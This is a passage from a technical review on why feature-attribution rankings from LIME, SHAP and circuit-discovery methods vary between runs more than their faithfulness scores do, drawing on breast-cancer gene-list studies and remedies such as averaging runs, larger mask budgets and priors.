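Deletion and insertion scores can stay nearly the same when the ranking changes, even though the tests use the ranking itself. The curve at each step depends only on which units the test has removed or restored so far, not on their order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the area under the insertion curve as the average, over every k from 1 to d, of how closely the output with only the top k units matches the output on the full input. Swapping the units ranked third and fourth changes only the top-three set, so only one of the d terms changes, and the average changes by 1/d of that amount.

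If the model adds up its units' effects, the change at that step is Δ and the area falls by Δ/d. More generally, each reversed pair lowers the area by the gap between its two weights, divided by d. In the ten-unit example, swapping two neighbours lowers the area by 0.002, while the average height of the best insertion curve is 1.155 above the output for an empty input. The area under the deletion curve rises by the same amount, since that curve is the insertion curve upside down.

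Reversing a pair with a large gap would cause a larger loss, but random errors rarely reverse such pairs. A pair's average loss is Δq/d, where Δ is its gap and q is the probability of a reversal, and it never exceeds 0.24s/d. Over all 45 pairs, the average loss adds up to about 0.008 per run, compared with 0.165 for a random order.

Some protocols are even coarser. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes deletion and insertion tests that change 5% of the tokens at each of 20 steps. In a 400-token text, each step covers 20 tokens, and reordering those 20 among themselves doesn't change the score. The tests also count how often the model's predicted class flips, so a change in probability that leaves the class the same doesn't affect the count.

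### Putting the two measures on the same scale

A sceptic could object that the comparison so far is unfair. R² and τ are on different scales, so a difference of 0.01 in one need not equal a difference of 0.01 in the other, and comparing their raw standard deviations would prove very little. Even scores with the same maximum can have different baselines. *Evaluation of Toxicogenomics Approaches for Assessing the Risk of Nongenotoxic Carcinogenicity* plots a classification score and a stability index that both have a maximum of 1, but random guessing gives 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second.

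A better approach is to compare each measure with its value for a random ranking. For R², we can shuffle the weights among the units and compute the score again. In the ten-unit example, shuffled weights have an average R² of 0.73, so the useful range runs from 0.73 to 0.90. Two runs typically differ by 0.005, which is 3% of that range. For rankings, two unrelated orders would disagree on 22.5 of the 45 pairs on average. Two runs disagree on 4.7 pairs, which is 21% as many.

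Rankings still change more than faithfulness scores after the correction here, but the gap is smaller when we compare each run with the best result rather than with another run. The average run falls short of the best result by 6% of the range in R² and 5% in the insertion area. Its τ with the true order is 0.87, a shortfall of 13%. The loss in ranking is about twice the loss in faithfulness, though this ratio would vary with the weights.

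Shuffling also shows when a score is steady only because it is insensitive to the order of the weights. If the ten weights ran from 0.199 down to 0.181, shuffling them would lower R² by less than 0.002, which is less than the spread between runs. R² would then barely depend on the order, so its stability would be no evidence that the order was right. A good average can also hide an error on the input that matters most, the one being explained. In tests by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), LIME sometimes had a lower average error over perturbed inputs than their own sparse linear explanations, which are forced to match the model's output exactly on the input being explained. LIME's surrogates consistently failed to match it on that input.

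The choice of test masks can also distort a comparison between runs. With 100 fresh masks, R² in the example has a sampling error of roughly 0.02, about four times the real variation between runs, so it is best to score every run on the same large set of masks.

The second is the choice of inputs. Some inputs are much easier to approximate with a linear surrogate than others, so R² might have a standard deviation of 0.1 across a dataset but only 0.005 across runs on any one input. A "±" next to an average R² usually mixes these two kinds of variation or covers only the variation across inputs. Testing the claim requires running the method several times on each input, computing the spread for each input, and then averaging those spreads. The masking protocol should also stay fixed, since *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of replacement for deleted features strongly affects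 which explanation method scores best on deletion and insertion.

### Breast cancer gene lists

Cancer researchers met the same problem in the early 2000s. Several teams had published lists of genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicted whether the cancer would spread. The lists predicted well but had almost no genes in common. Differences in patients, equipment and analysis were a plausible cause. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed those differences by reanalysing one dataset of 96 patients with one method, which ranked 5,852 genes by their correlation with survival and kept the top 70.

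The gene list still changed between bootstrap samples of 77 patients (random samples with replacement), and two top-70 lists shared only 12.2 genes on average. The paper gives three reasons: many genes were correlated with survival, the differences between those correlations were small, and the correlations fluctuated strongly from sample to sample. The important genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, with a sampling error of about 0.1, so the list was full of near-ties.

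Yet prediction accuracy hardly fell when Ein-Dor and colleagues used lower-ranked genes. They built classifiers from successive groups of 70 genes further down the ranking, and seven did as well as the top 70, including one made from the genes ranked 701 to 770. In more than 70% of 1,000 random splits of the patients, at least one lower-ranked group matched or beat the top one. These comparisons are rough because each test set had only 19 patients, which makes the error rate of any one classifier uncertain by about ten percentage points.

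A larger study, Kim (2009), *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, supports the main finding. It pooled eight datasets with 1,372 usable samples and repeatedly drew training sets from them. With 100 training samples, two lists of 100 genes overlapped by 1.3% on average, but the resulting classifiers gave the same prediction for 83% of new patients. With 500 samples, the predictions agreed for 97% of new patients, but even with 600 the lists overlapped by only 17%. Part of this contrast comes from chance agreement, since two classifiers that each call half the patients high-risk would agree 50% of the time by chance. But 83% is still about two-thirds of the way from 50% to perfect agreement, while an overlap of 1.3% is close to none. The predictions were often wrong despite this agreement, with a best average error rate of about 35%.

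Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, compared 47 published gene lists with random sets of genes of the same size. For 28 of the 47, the association with survival was not significantly stronger than for random sets, and over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significant predictors of survival. They traced this to cell proliferation, which affects survival and was correlated with 58% of the genes measured. Almost any large set of genes contains that signal, so predictive success was poor evidence that the particular genes on a list mattered. This is a strong practical reason to include a random ranking in any faithfulness test.

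Models with similar average scores can also give different answers for individuals. *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures* tested nine gene lists on seven datasets and found very similar accuracy, but all nine gave the same risk group for only 50% of tumours. Requiring all nine to match is a strict test, so any two of them may have agreed much more often.

The gene studies drew new patients, whereas repeating an explanation draws new masks for a fixed model. They also dealt with thousands of features and fewer than 1,400 samples. They are still a useful precedent because the mechanism is the same. Many features have similar scores, the errors in those scores are as large as the gaps between them, and the prediction depends on the total signal rather than on which features supply it.

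### When faithfulness scores change too

The argument holds only when errors are small and the score averages over many masks or steps. It fails when a run drops a strong unit from the support. Dropping a unit with weight w adds w²/4 to the squared error if the other weights stay the same. In the ten-unit example, losing the top unit would reduce R² from 0.90 to 0.72, while losing the weakest would reduce it by only 0.02. R² can fall further if LASSO drops the top unit because its column happens to resemble the second unit's in that run. The second unit may then take on all the missing weight. That fits the run's own masks, but on fresh masks, where the two columns differ, R² would fall to about 0.53.

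A fixed limit on the number of units can make confusing even two nearly tied units lower R² more. If the surrogate keeps five of the ten units, replacing the fifth with the sixth lowers R² by 0.018, four times the usual spread between runs. If it keeps all ten, swapping the weights of the same two units lowers R² by 0.002.

**Strong interactions and small budgets** also make faithfulness scores unstable, because the loss in R² is proportional to 1 − R*² and to d/n. The best surrogate for the bridge text has an R² of only 0.78. With 20 masks, and with n − d − 1 in place of n, R² would average about 0.68 and vary by about 0.06 between runs. Even the nearly linear ten-unit model would drop to about 0.79 with 20 masks, with a spread of at least 0.05. If the best R² were 0.3 and a run used 64 masks for 30 units, unpenalized least squares would often predict fresh masks worse than a constant would.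 In all these cases, both the rankings and the faithfulness scores would be unstable.

When only the top one or two units are deleted, averaging no longer dampens the effect of ranking changes. In the bridge example, deleting sentence 3 lowers the log-probability of "1931" by 0.07, and deleting sentence 5 lowers it by 0.02. A run that swaps the two therefore cuts the top-one score by more than two thirds. The top-two score stays at 3.88 if these sentences rank first and second in either order, but falls to 0.07 or less if another sentence replaces one of them.

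Redundancy can make this worse. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of five copies of a fact remains, and the test deletes the top five units. The output falls from 1 to 0 if the run ranks all five copies in the top five, but stays at 1 if it misses even one. With 100 masks, some runs can easily find all five while others miss one, so the deletion score jumps between its two extremes.

### When one swap is expensive

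High rank agreement can also miss important errors. *PruneShift* (Ye and Zhang, 2026) studies neural network pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller. A surrogate predicts how much each pruning option would harm performance, and a program picks the option with the lowest predicted loss. Ye and Zhang prove that the surrogate can rank N options almost perfectly and the program can still pick an arbitrarily bad one.

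The proof uses a single swap. Let the best option have a true loss of 0 and the second-best a loss of M, with all the others higher. The surrogate exchanges the values of the first two and gets everything else exactly right. It then picks the second option, at a cost of M. Only one pair is out of order, so

$$\tau=1-\frac{4}{N(N-1)},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{12}{N(N^2-1)}$$

With ten options, τ is 0.96 and Spearman's ρ is 0.99. As N grows, both approach 1 and the root mean squared error, M√(2/N), approaches zero. But the loss from the decision stays at M, which can be any size.

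The proof ranks pruning options, but the formulas for τ and ρ apply equally to a list of units. Swaps in that list matter to anyone who uses only the top of an explanation, for example to quote one sentence as the source of an answer. Random masks seldom reverse two units with very different weights, so a harmful swap will usually involve units that differ in some way the weights do not measure. Two passages may affect the model almost equally, for instance, even though one comes from an official record and the other from an anonymous forum post. The explanation could switch from one to the other with a τ of 0.96 and a steady R².

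Ye and Zhang also give a condition that rules out such a swap: no estimate is off by more than ε, and the best option leads by more than 2ε. The same reasoning applies to any pair of units. In the ten-unit example, though, keeping all ten errors within ε in 95% of runs requires an ε of about 0.056, so the condition guarantees the order of only 10 of the 45 pairs.

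## Experiments that measured both stability and faithfulness

Few studies rerun an explanation with new masks and report how much both its ranking and its faithfulness scores vary. Most give a faithfulness score without reporting how much it varies between runs, or resample something other than masks. Their results are still useful if we keep track of what changed between runs.

### LIME on document images

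*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* comes closest to the right design. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confused. Each mask gave every region of the page an equal chance of being kept or blacked out, and they varied the number of masks from 100 to 8,000.

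The surrogate had no sparsity penalty, so every region received a weight and none could drop out of the support. The locality kernel had little effect, since on a page with 16 or more regions the effective sample size would be at least 85% of the number of masks.

The nine set-ups differed in how they divided the page. Two used the superpixel algorithms Quickshift and SLIC. The others used boxes around text found by character-recognition software, a regular grid, or text boxes plus a grid over the rest of the page.

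| Units | Spearman between runs | R² | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and 1×1 grid | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
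| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

(The paper's text gives the 4×4 grid a deletion area of 0.389 instead of 0.126. That is the insertion area of the 10×10 set-up, so the text probably repeats the wrong number.)

Across the nine set-ups, stability (the Spearman column) and fit (the R² column) are only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Stability depends more on the number of regions. When the grid around the text boxes changes from 10×10 to 30×10, the Spearman correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.62, but R² rises from 0.24 to 0.29.

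This rise in R² may not be real, because the paper doesn't say whether the researchers computed R² on fresh masks. If they used the same masks they used for fitting, extra regions would raise R² automatically. With 1,000 masks and 300 regions, R² would be about 0.30 even if no region had any effect. The same problem could explain why Quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC even though its rankings are much less stable.

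Insertion scores follow stability more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but with one large exception. Adding a single region for everything outside the text boxes cuts the insertion area from 0.764 to 0.179, while the Spearman correlation falls only from 0.933 to 0.875. Part of the drop in insertion area may come from the test itself, because LIME probably never hides the background when it uses only text boxes, so the two tests start from different blank pages.

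The paper doesn't define its ± margins, but they almost certainly show the spread across pages and not across runs, because the stability score already averages over all pairs of runs and leaves one number per page. If so, the margins don't contradict the claim, even though they reach 0.30 for the insertion area and only 0.08 for the Spearman correlation. The paper also omits the number of runs and the mask budget behind these averages.

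This study shows that the choice of units can make LIME's rankings very stable or very unstable, and that R² is a poor predictor of their stability. It does not test whether a given page's rankings change more than its faithfulness scores.

A check of 60 RVL-CDIP pages gives a reason not to rely on stability alone. Documents in this dataset often carry printed identification codes that give away the category. The text-box explanations ranked such a code first on 15 of the pages. On those same 15 pages, the SLIC explanations ranked the code among the top five regions only five times, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. SLIC's rankings were fairly repeatable, so most reruns would probably have missed the shortcut too.

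*Inpainting Insights* (2026) also reran LIME with new masks and fixed superpixels, ten times on each of 100 images. Kendall's W for the ten superpixels with the largest average weights was 0.889, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.88. LIME-G, which fills hidden regions with generated image content, had a W of 0.723, corresponding to a correlation of 0.69. Rankings were less stable when the masked images were more realistic. Both scores exclude superpixels with smaller average weights, whose order would probably have varied more.

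### Tabular data: stable weights and a poor fit

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, report results that appear to contradict the claim that rankings change more than faithfulness scores. They explained a neural network's predictions on eight tabular datasets and repeated each explanation with new random samples. For standard LIME with a linear surrogate, the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations ranged from 0.980 to 0.999, while R² ranged from 0.243 to 0.886. On California Housing, similarity was 0.999 ± 0.000 and R² was 0.297 ± 0.148.

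As in the document study, the ± probably measures variation between records, not between runs. Cosine similarity also changes little when units change order. In the earlier ten-unit example, two runs have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 but disagree about the top unit 42% of the time. LIME's 0.980 on a dataset of handwritten digits with 64 features could therefore occur alongside many changes of rank. The 0.999 on California Housing is stronger evidence of stable rankings, because if the ten example weights had that similarity, neighbouring units would change order in less than 2% of pairs of runs.

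LIME was probably stable but unfaithful on that dataset. This doesn't conflict with the theory, which concerns how much R² varies between runs, not how high it is. A straight line fitted to a curved function can be a bad approximation and still be the same in every run.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also replaced the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which has gradual splits instead of sharp ones. R² rose on seven of the eight datasets, in one case from 0.297 to 0.960, but cosine similarity fell on all eight. DLIME fits its surrogate to a cluster of real records, without random sampling. Its stability was a perfect 1.000 throughout, but its R² of 0.260 on California Housing was the lowest of any method tested there.

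*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared weights with ranks more directly, by applying several measures to the same repeated explanations of a fixed model. For each measure, it counted how often two runs disagreed by more than a threshold taken from randomized explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, the Euclidean distance between the weights exceeded its threshold in 0% of comparisons (rounded). Disagreement about the top three features, measured by the Jaccard index, exceeded its threshold in 10–65% of comparisons, depending on the model and settings.

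The top feature sometimes changed too. When KernelSHAP explained one neural network on the loan data, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs with randomly chosen background records and in 32% with more carefully chosen ones. On two other datasets, the usual top feature kept its place in 96–97% of runs. Near-ties at the top of the loan data's rankings would explain the difference between datasets.

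A fit score for KernelSHAP would have added little. KernelSHAP forces its weights to add up to the model's output, so the error in that sum is zero, apart from rounding, however much the ranking changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) checked the sum in 3,240 explanations, and the error never exceeded 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If this error were used as the faithfulness score, rankings would appear to change more than faithfulness whenever they changed at all.

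The paper's other result is more informative because LIME's R² can vary. Grouping people's ages into three bins changed LIME's weight for age by more than its normal variation between repeats, but the median R² hardly changed. This experiment changed the data rather than the masks, but the result is what one would expect if R² is flat near the best weights.

### Studies that resample the data

In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured fit and stability on seven datasets with a different kind of surrogate. They trained a random forest, used SHAP to pick its most important features overall, and fitted a linear formula to the forest's predictions from those features. They then drew 50 bootstrap samples of the records, refitted the formula to each one, and measured how far the coefficients moved relative to their original size. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times per dataset.

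On California Housing, R² was 0.777 ± 0.018 over the 20 repetitions, but the coefficients changed by an average of 65% of their original size. On Bike Sharing, R² was only 0.400, but the coefficients changed by 13%. On a power plant dataset, R² was 0.976 and the coefficients changed by 1%. A user who saw only R² would have trusted the California Housing coefficients more than the Bike Sharing ones, although they were far less repeatable.

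This support is weaker than it looks because Kim and colleagues computed R² on the same records they used for the fit. In an earlier experiment, they kept the California Housing features, replaced the house prices with an artificial target, and tested the formula on new records. R² was then 0.221 ± 0.959, so it must have been well below zero in some repetitions. The two results are not strictly comparable because the targets differ, but they suggest that fluctuating coefficients can make predictions on new data much worse, and that R² computed on the original records would not reveal this. Within California Housing, repetitions with a better fit also tended to have more stable coefficients, with a correlation of 0.65.

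Kim and colleagues also prove that neither measure can replace the other. In one example, the model's output is exactly X₁ + X₂, where the two features have correlation ρ, so a linear formula has an R² of 1. A small error δ in the features' measured relationship with the output moves one coefficient up and the other down by δ/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.05, the coefficients become 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1, but R² falls only to 0.987. Their example of the opposite case is a curved function of one feature. That feature's coefficient is easy to estimate but explains almost none of the output.

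Gan and colleagues studied global feature rankings on a larger scale. They split each dataset into training and test records 100 times, retrained the models, and compared the resulting lists of top features. They left out LIME because it explains individual predictions. The feature lists were less stable than the models' predictions, as in the breast cancer studies. On a DNA sequence dataset, one method based on a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method was below 0.3.

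More accurate models did not have more stable rankings. When Gan and colleagues plotted stability against accuracy for the methods on each dataset, most of the fitted lines were flat and only two had a significant slope. One came from neural networks that did badly on both measures. When they compared datasets for each method, no slope was significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction is strict and the results were scattered, so the tests could have missed a modest relationship.

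Accuracy also measures how well a model predicts the world, not how well an explanation matches the model. An explanation of an inaccurate model can be perfectly faithful. The study is therefore evidence that good predictions do not guarantee repeatable rankings, but it does not show how faithfulness scores behave.

An older experiment varied only the random seed of the explanation method. In *The best way to select features?*, Man and Chan (2020) ranked the features of random forests with LIME, SHAP and a third method, then retrained the forests on the top features alone. The ranks became steadily more stable as the number of repeats behind each ranking increased from 1 to 1,000, but prediction did not clearly improve on three of the four datasets. For example, with LIME's features on synthetic data, AUROC was 0.836 with one repeat, 0.856 with 100 and 0.846 with 1,000.

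The exception was the Boston house price dataset, where R² with LIME's features rose from 0.69 to 0.89. It was also the only dataset on which the rankings became completely stable. The test sets were small, with about 100 records for Boston and 200 for the synthetic data, so a single comparison could easily mislead in either direction.

### A good fit with the wrong solution

Surrogates can also fit well and give a stable but wrong answer. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) could measure this in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* because they knew the exact answer. They trained a model to forecast retail order sizes from 15 features. For each of the 32,768 subsets of features, they calculated how much the forecasts varied when those features varied and the rest stayed at their averages.

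Delbianco and Tohmé's explanation is the nucleolus, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among features. A group of features has a shortfall when its credit is less than what the group achieves alone. The nucleolus makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Delbianco and Tohmé computed the exact nucleolus from all subsets of the features. They then fitted LASSO surrogates to 2,000 random subsets and compared each surrogate's nucleolus with the exact one. The surrogates had terms for pairs of features, and some also had terms for triples.

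| Largest interaction | Non-zero terms | R² on unseen subsets | Largest error in a feature's share | Spearman with exact ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 23 | 0.865 | 0.169 | 0.914 |
| Pairs | 119 | 0.898 | 0.184 | 0.914 |
| Triples | 68 | 0.973 | 0.128 | 0.882 |
| Triples | 142 | 0.991 | 0.074 | 0.950 |
| Triples | 498 | 0.997 | 0.018 | 0.989 |

An error of 0.18 is large when the most important feature has a share of only 0.43. Adding more pairs raised R² but slightly increased the error. A triple surrogate with an R² of 0.973 ranked the features less accurately than the pair surrogates. Delbianco and Tohmé tried another surrogate that reduced to separate effects with no interactions. Its R² was 0.32, yet its error of 0.17 was about the same as that of the pair surrogates.

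The reason is a theorem in the paper that the nucleolus of a surrogate with no interactions beyond pairs always equals its Shapley values. The retail model's exact nucleolus differed from its Shapley values, so no pair surrogate could reproduce it. This error is systematic, so refitting the surrogates on new random subsets, which Delbianco and Tohmé did not do, would probably have given a similar wrong answer. Their result shows that a high overall R² does not validate the ranking, but it provides little evidence about variation between runs.

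They did test repeatability on another model, which predicted mobile phone prices from seven features. Across 50 bootstrap samples of the phones, the rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.90 with the ranking from the full data. The same model shows how little deletion scores depend on the weights an explanation gives to features. The nucleolus, SHAP and LIME ranked the features identically, so all three had a deletion score of 0.980, compared with 0.666 for a random order, even though LIME gave the main camera 15% of the credit and the nucleolus gave it 7%.

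### Circuits inside language models

Research on the internal workings of language models uses a similar selection step to find circuits, which are small sets of connections within a network that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. Researchers score each connection by how much the output changes when they replace its signal with the signal from an altered prompt. They then average the scores over many prompts and keep the strongest connections.

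In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated this search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. They used three small models and three tasks: completing a range of years with a later year, working out who receives an object in a story, and matching a verb to its subject. They reported the Jaccard index between circuits, along with the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers).

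| Task and model | Circuit error (± standard deviation) | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Receiver, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Receiver, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Receiver, GPT-2 small | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Verb, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.66 |
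| Verb, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Verb, GPT-2 small | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 1.00 |

The Llama results for the year task are the clearest support in these studies for the claim that rankings change more than faithfulness scores. The error varied by about two percentage points, while two circuits of equal size would typically have shared only 50–60% of their connections. Both figures come from the same repetitions, so they reflect the same source of variation.

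The other Llama results are less persuasive. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two-thirds or more of the prompts has not captured the behaviour, and a steady error could just mean that the circuits failed equally badly. Random circuits of the same size would be a useful baseline.

GPT-2 small showed the opposite pattern on the verb task, where all 100 searches found the same circuit but the error still varied. That variation must have come from the prompts used to test the circuit. Differences between test prompts probably also inflated the spread of errors in the other rows, so a fixed set of prompts would have made the contrast with the overlap larger.

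Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings of the search. For the year task on the Instruct model, six of seven settings gave an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but the Jaccard index between their circuits and the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. The lowest value is partly due to size, because a circuit of 10 connections can have a Jaccard index of at most 0.36 with one of 28, but it is still far below that limit. The seventh setting doubled the error to 0.41, so the error did depend on some settings.

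Noisy scores explain much of the instability. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied across prompts, with a standard deviation typically about half its average. Researchers often use a fast approximation instead, and its standard deviation was frequently larger than its average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on the verb task would meet this standard.

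## More masks, repeated runs and averaging

Rankings are unstable when the errors in the weights are as large as the gaps between them, so the obvious remedy is to shrink the errors. A user can draw more masks in a single run, or run the method several times and average each unit's weight. For least squares the two are almost equivalent. The average of R independent runs has a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt R}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{Rn}}$$

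which is also the error of one run with Rn masks.

One large run is slightly better than the average of several small ones, because each small run has to separate the effects of the d units again. Pooling eight runs of 100 masks into one fit reduces the error by about 5% for ten units and 28% for 50. If each run has fewer masks than units, least squares may work only on the pooled masks.

Separate runs let a user estimate s directly from their spread, though this estimate is typically off by about 35% with five runs and 24% with ten. A user who saves the masks and outputs can still take the final weights from the pooled fit.

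### How many runs a pair of units needs

Two averaged explanations put a pair of units in opposite orders with probability 2q(1 − q), as before, except that s/√R replaces s. To keep this below 5%, q must be below 0.0257, so the gap Δ between the target weights must be at least 1.95 standard errors of the difference. Solving for R gives

$$R\approx\frac{7.6\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The next table assumes runs of 100 masks with σ = 0.1, so that s = 0.02.

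| Gap between target weights | Runs to average | Total masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 3,100 |
| 0.005 | 122 | 12,200 |
| 0 | no number is enough | – |

Averaging eight runs is enough to order one pair of units reliably, but not a whole list. In the earlier ten-unit example, the units in each of the nine neighbouring pairs are 0.02 apart, so the rankings from two separate eight-run averages would still differ somewhere about a third of the time.

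A user who doesn't know the gaps can estimate the benefit of averaging from the correlation between single runs. If the weights from two runs have a correlation of ρ and independent errors, two averages of R runs each have a correlation of Rρ/(1 + (R − 1)ρ). Rank correlations roughly follow this formula. In *Inpainting Insights*, the average correlation between runs was 0.88 for LIME and 0.69 for LIME-G, so averaging three runs of LIME-G should bring it to about LIME's level. LILI, another variant that fills hidden regions with realistic content, had a Kendall's W of 0.852, or a correlation of 0.84, and would need two runs to reach that level.

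### Averaging sparse explanations

With LASSO, averaging and pooling give different answers. Averaging applies LASSO's soft-thresholding before the noise has cancelled out, while pooling applies it afterwards. With s = 0.02 and a threshold of 0.04, the results are:

| Target weight | Average of many 100-mask runs | One very large run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
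| 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.230 | 0.230 |

Averaging across runs turns the sharp cut-off into a gradual one. A unit exactly at the threshold enters the explanation in half the runs, with a typical weight of 0.016 when it does, so its average weight settles at 0.008.

Averaging does not remove the shrinkage, however, because the weights of strong units shrink by 0.04 in every run. A single run on the pooled masks has less noise, so it can use a weaker penalty. With 800 masks, λ = 0.0035 admits irrelevant units as rarely as λ = 0.01 does with 100 masks, and it shrinks the weights by only 0.014.

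Averaging also gives more units a non-zero weight. A unit with no effect is selected in about 5% of runs, so its average is non-zero 31% of the time after eight runs and 90% of the time after 50. If there are 20 such units, about six will have a small average weight after eight runs. The explanation therefore needs a final cut, such as keeping only the K largest averages. Refitting those K units by least squares on all the pooled masks then removes the shrinkage.

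The average should count a missing unit as zero. With LIME's refit, a unit with a target weight of 0.02 is selected only when its estimate happens to be large, so its average over the runs that select it is 0.050. A unit with a target weight of 0.05 averages 0.060 in the same way, so the two look almost equal. Counting absences as zeros gives averages of 0.008 and 0.042.

### Testing whether a run has enough masks

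A fixed budget is wasteful for easy predictions and too small for hard ones. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to choose the budget during the run:

1. Draw n samples and follow the LASSO path until the next feature has to enter.
2. For the two leading candidates, compute ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, the average product of each one's column with the current residual.
3. Check whether a fresh set of samples would probably give the same order. The choice passes if ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ exceeds Z√(2v/n), where v is the variance of the difference between the two products and Z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate.
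4. If the gap reaches only a smaller value Z′, increase n to n(Z/Z′)² and start again.

If 1,000 samples give a Z′ of 0.5, for example, the next attempt uses about 10,800. The test would keep failing for two equally important features, so the user sets a maximum n, at which S-LIME stops testing and returns the current order.

On the breast tumour case described earlier, with a maximum of 10,000 samples, the Jaccard index for the top five features rose from 0.59 to 0.85. Over 50 cases, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. For the sepsis network, with a maximum of 100,000 samples, it rose from 0.34 to 0.99. LIME had 1,000 samples throughout, so much of the gain may come from using more samples.

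The test also has gaps. In the experiments, it compared only the top two candidates, although a third could overtake both in another run. And it checks the order in which features enter the path, which can differ from the order of their refitted weights.

### Sampling near the input and choosing the kernel width

A narrow kernel gives most of LIME's masks almost no weight. GLIME, which Tan and colleagues proposed in 2023, draws masks near the input to begin with and counts them all equally. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each superpixel independently with probability

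$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\nu^2}}$$

where ν is the kernel width. With enough samples it gives the same weights as LIME. At a width of 1 and with 20 superpixels, 2,000 of LIME's weighted masks are worth only about 42 equally weighted ones, while GLIME gets the full value of all 2,000.

On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues found that GLIME was stable with 200 to 400 samples at a width of 0.25, where LIME's index stayed near 0.4 with more than 2,000. But at that width the formula keeps each superpixel with a probability of 0.9999999. If the experiment followed the formula, nearly every run of 400 masks would have consisted of 400 copies of the unmasked photograph. Those runs would agree perfectly but contain no information about which superpixels matter.

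The results at wider kernels are better evidence. At a width of 1, GLIME-Binomial hides each superpixel in 27% of masks, and it still needed fewer samples than LIME. A second version, GLIME-Gauss, avoids the problem by adding random noise to the image instead of hiding parts of it, but it measures how the model reacts to small changes, not to missing regions.

In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) treated the kernel width as a trade-off between stability and fit. A wider kernel lets more samples count, which makes the weights more stable, but the linear formula must fit a larger and more curved region, so R² falls. The user chooses a minimum R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that reaches it.

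In one example the search used 20 random widths and 40 refinements, a total of 60 LIME runs. Averaging 60 runs at a fixed width would cut the error by a factor of almost eight without changing what the weights describe. Visani and colleagues also measured stability with the CSI, so some of the improvement at larger widths may come from better confidence intervals rather than steadier weights.

### Adding prior knowledge

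Zhao and colleagues took a different route with BayLIME, which combines the estimates from a run with a prior estimate of the weights. For a single standardized feature and equally weighted samples, the result is

$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,\mu_0+\frac{n}{k+n}\,\hat w$$

where μ₀ is the prior estimate and k is the number of samples it is worth. With k = 200 and n = 100, the weights vary a third as much between runs, as if the user had averaged nine runs, and the model answers no extra queries.

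Adding a prior need not make the ranking more stable. If the prior gives two units the same weight, it shrinks the gap between them by the same factor as the noise, so they change order as often as before. The prior can steady their order only if it gives them different weights. The experiments fit this explanation. Over 200 repeated explanations of house price predictions, BayLIME with an uninformative prior was no more consistent than LIME, while priors taken from explanations of similar houses improved consistency.

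Priors can also add information. When Zhao and colleagues took their priors from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's gradients, BayLIME had better deletion and insertion scores than LIME at 100 to 400 samples. But a bad prior can, in their words, make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

### Pairing each mask with its complement

Recent work on Shapley values draws masks in pairs to get more accurate estimates from the same number of queries. The second mask in each pair is the complement of the first, so it keeps exactly the units the first one hides.

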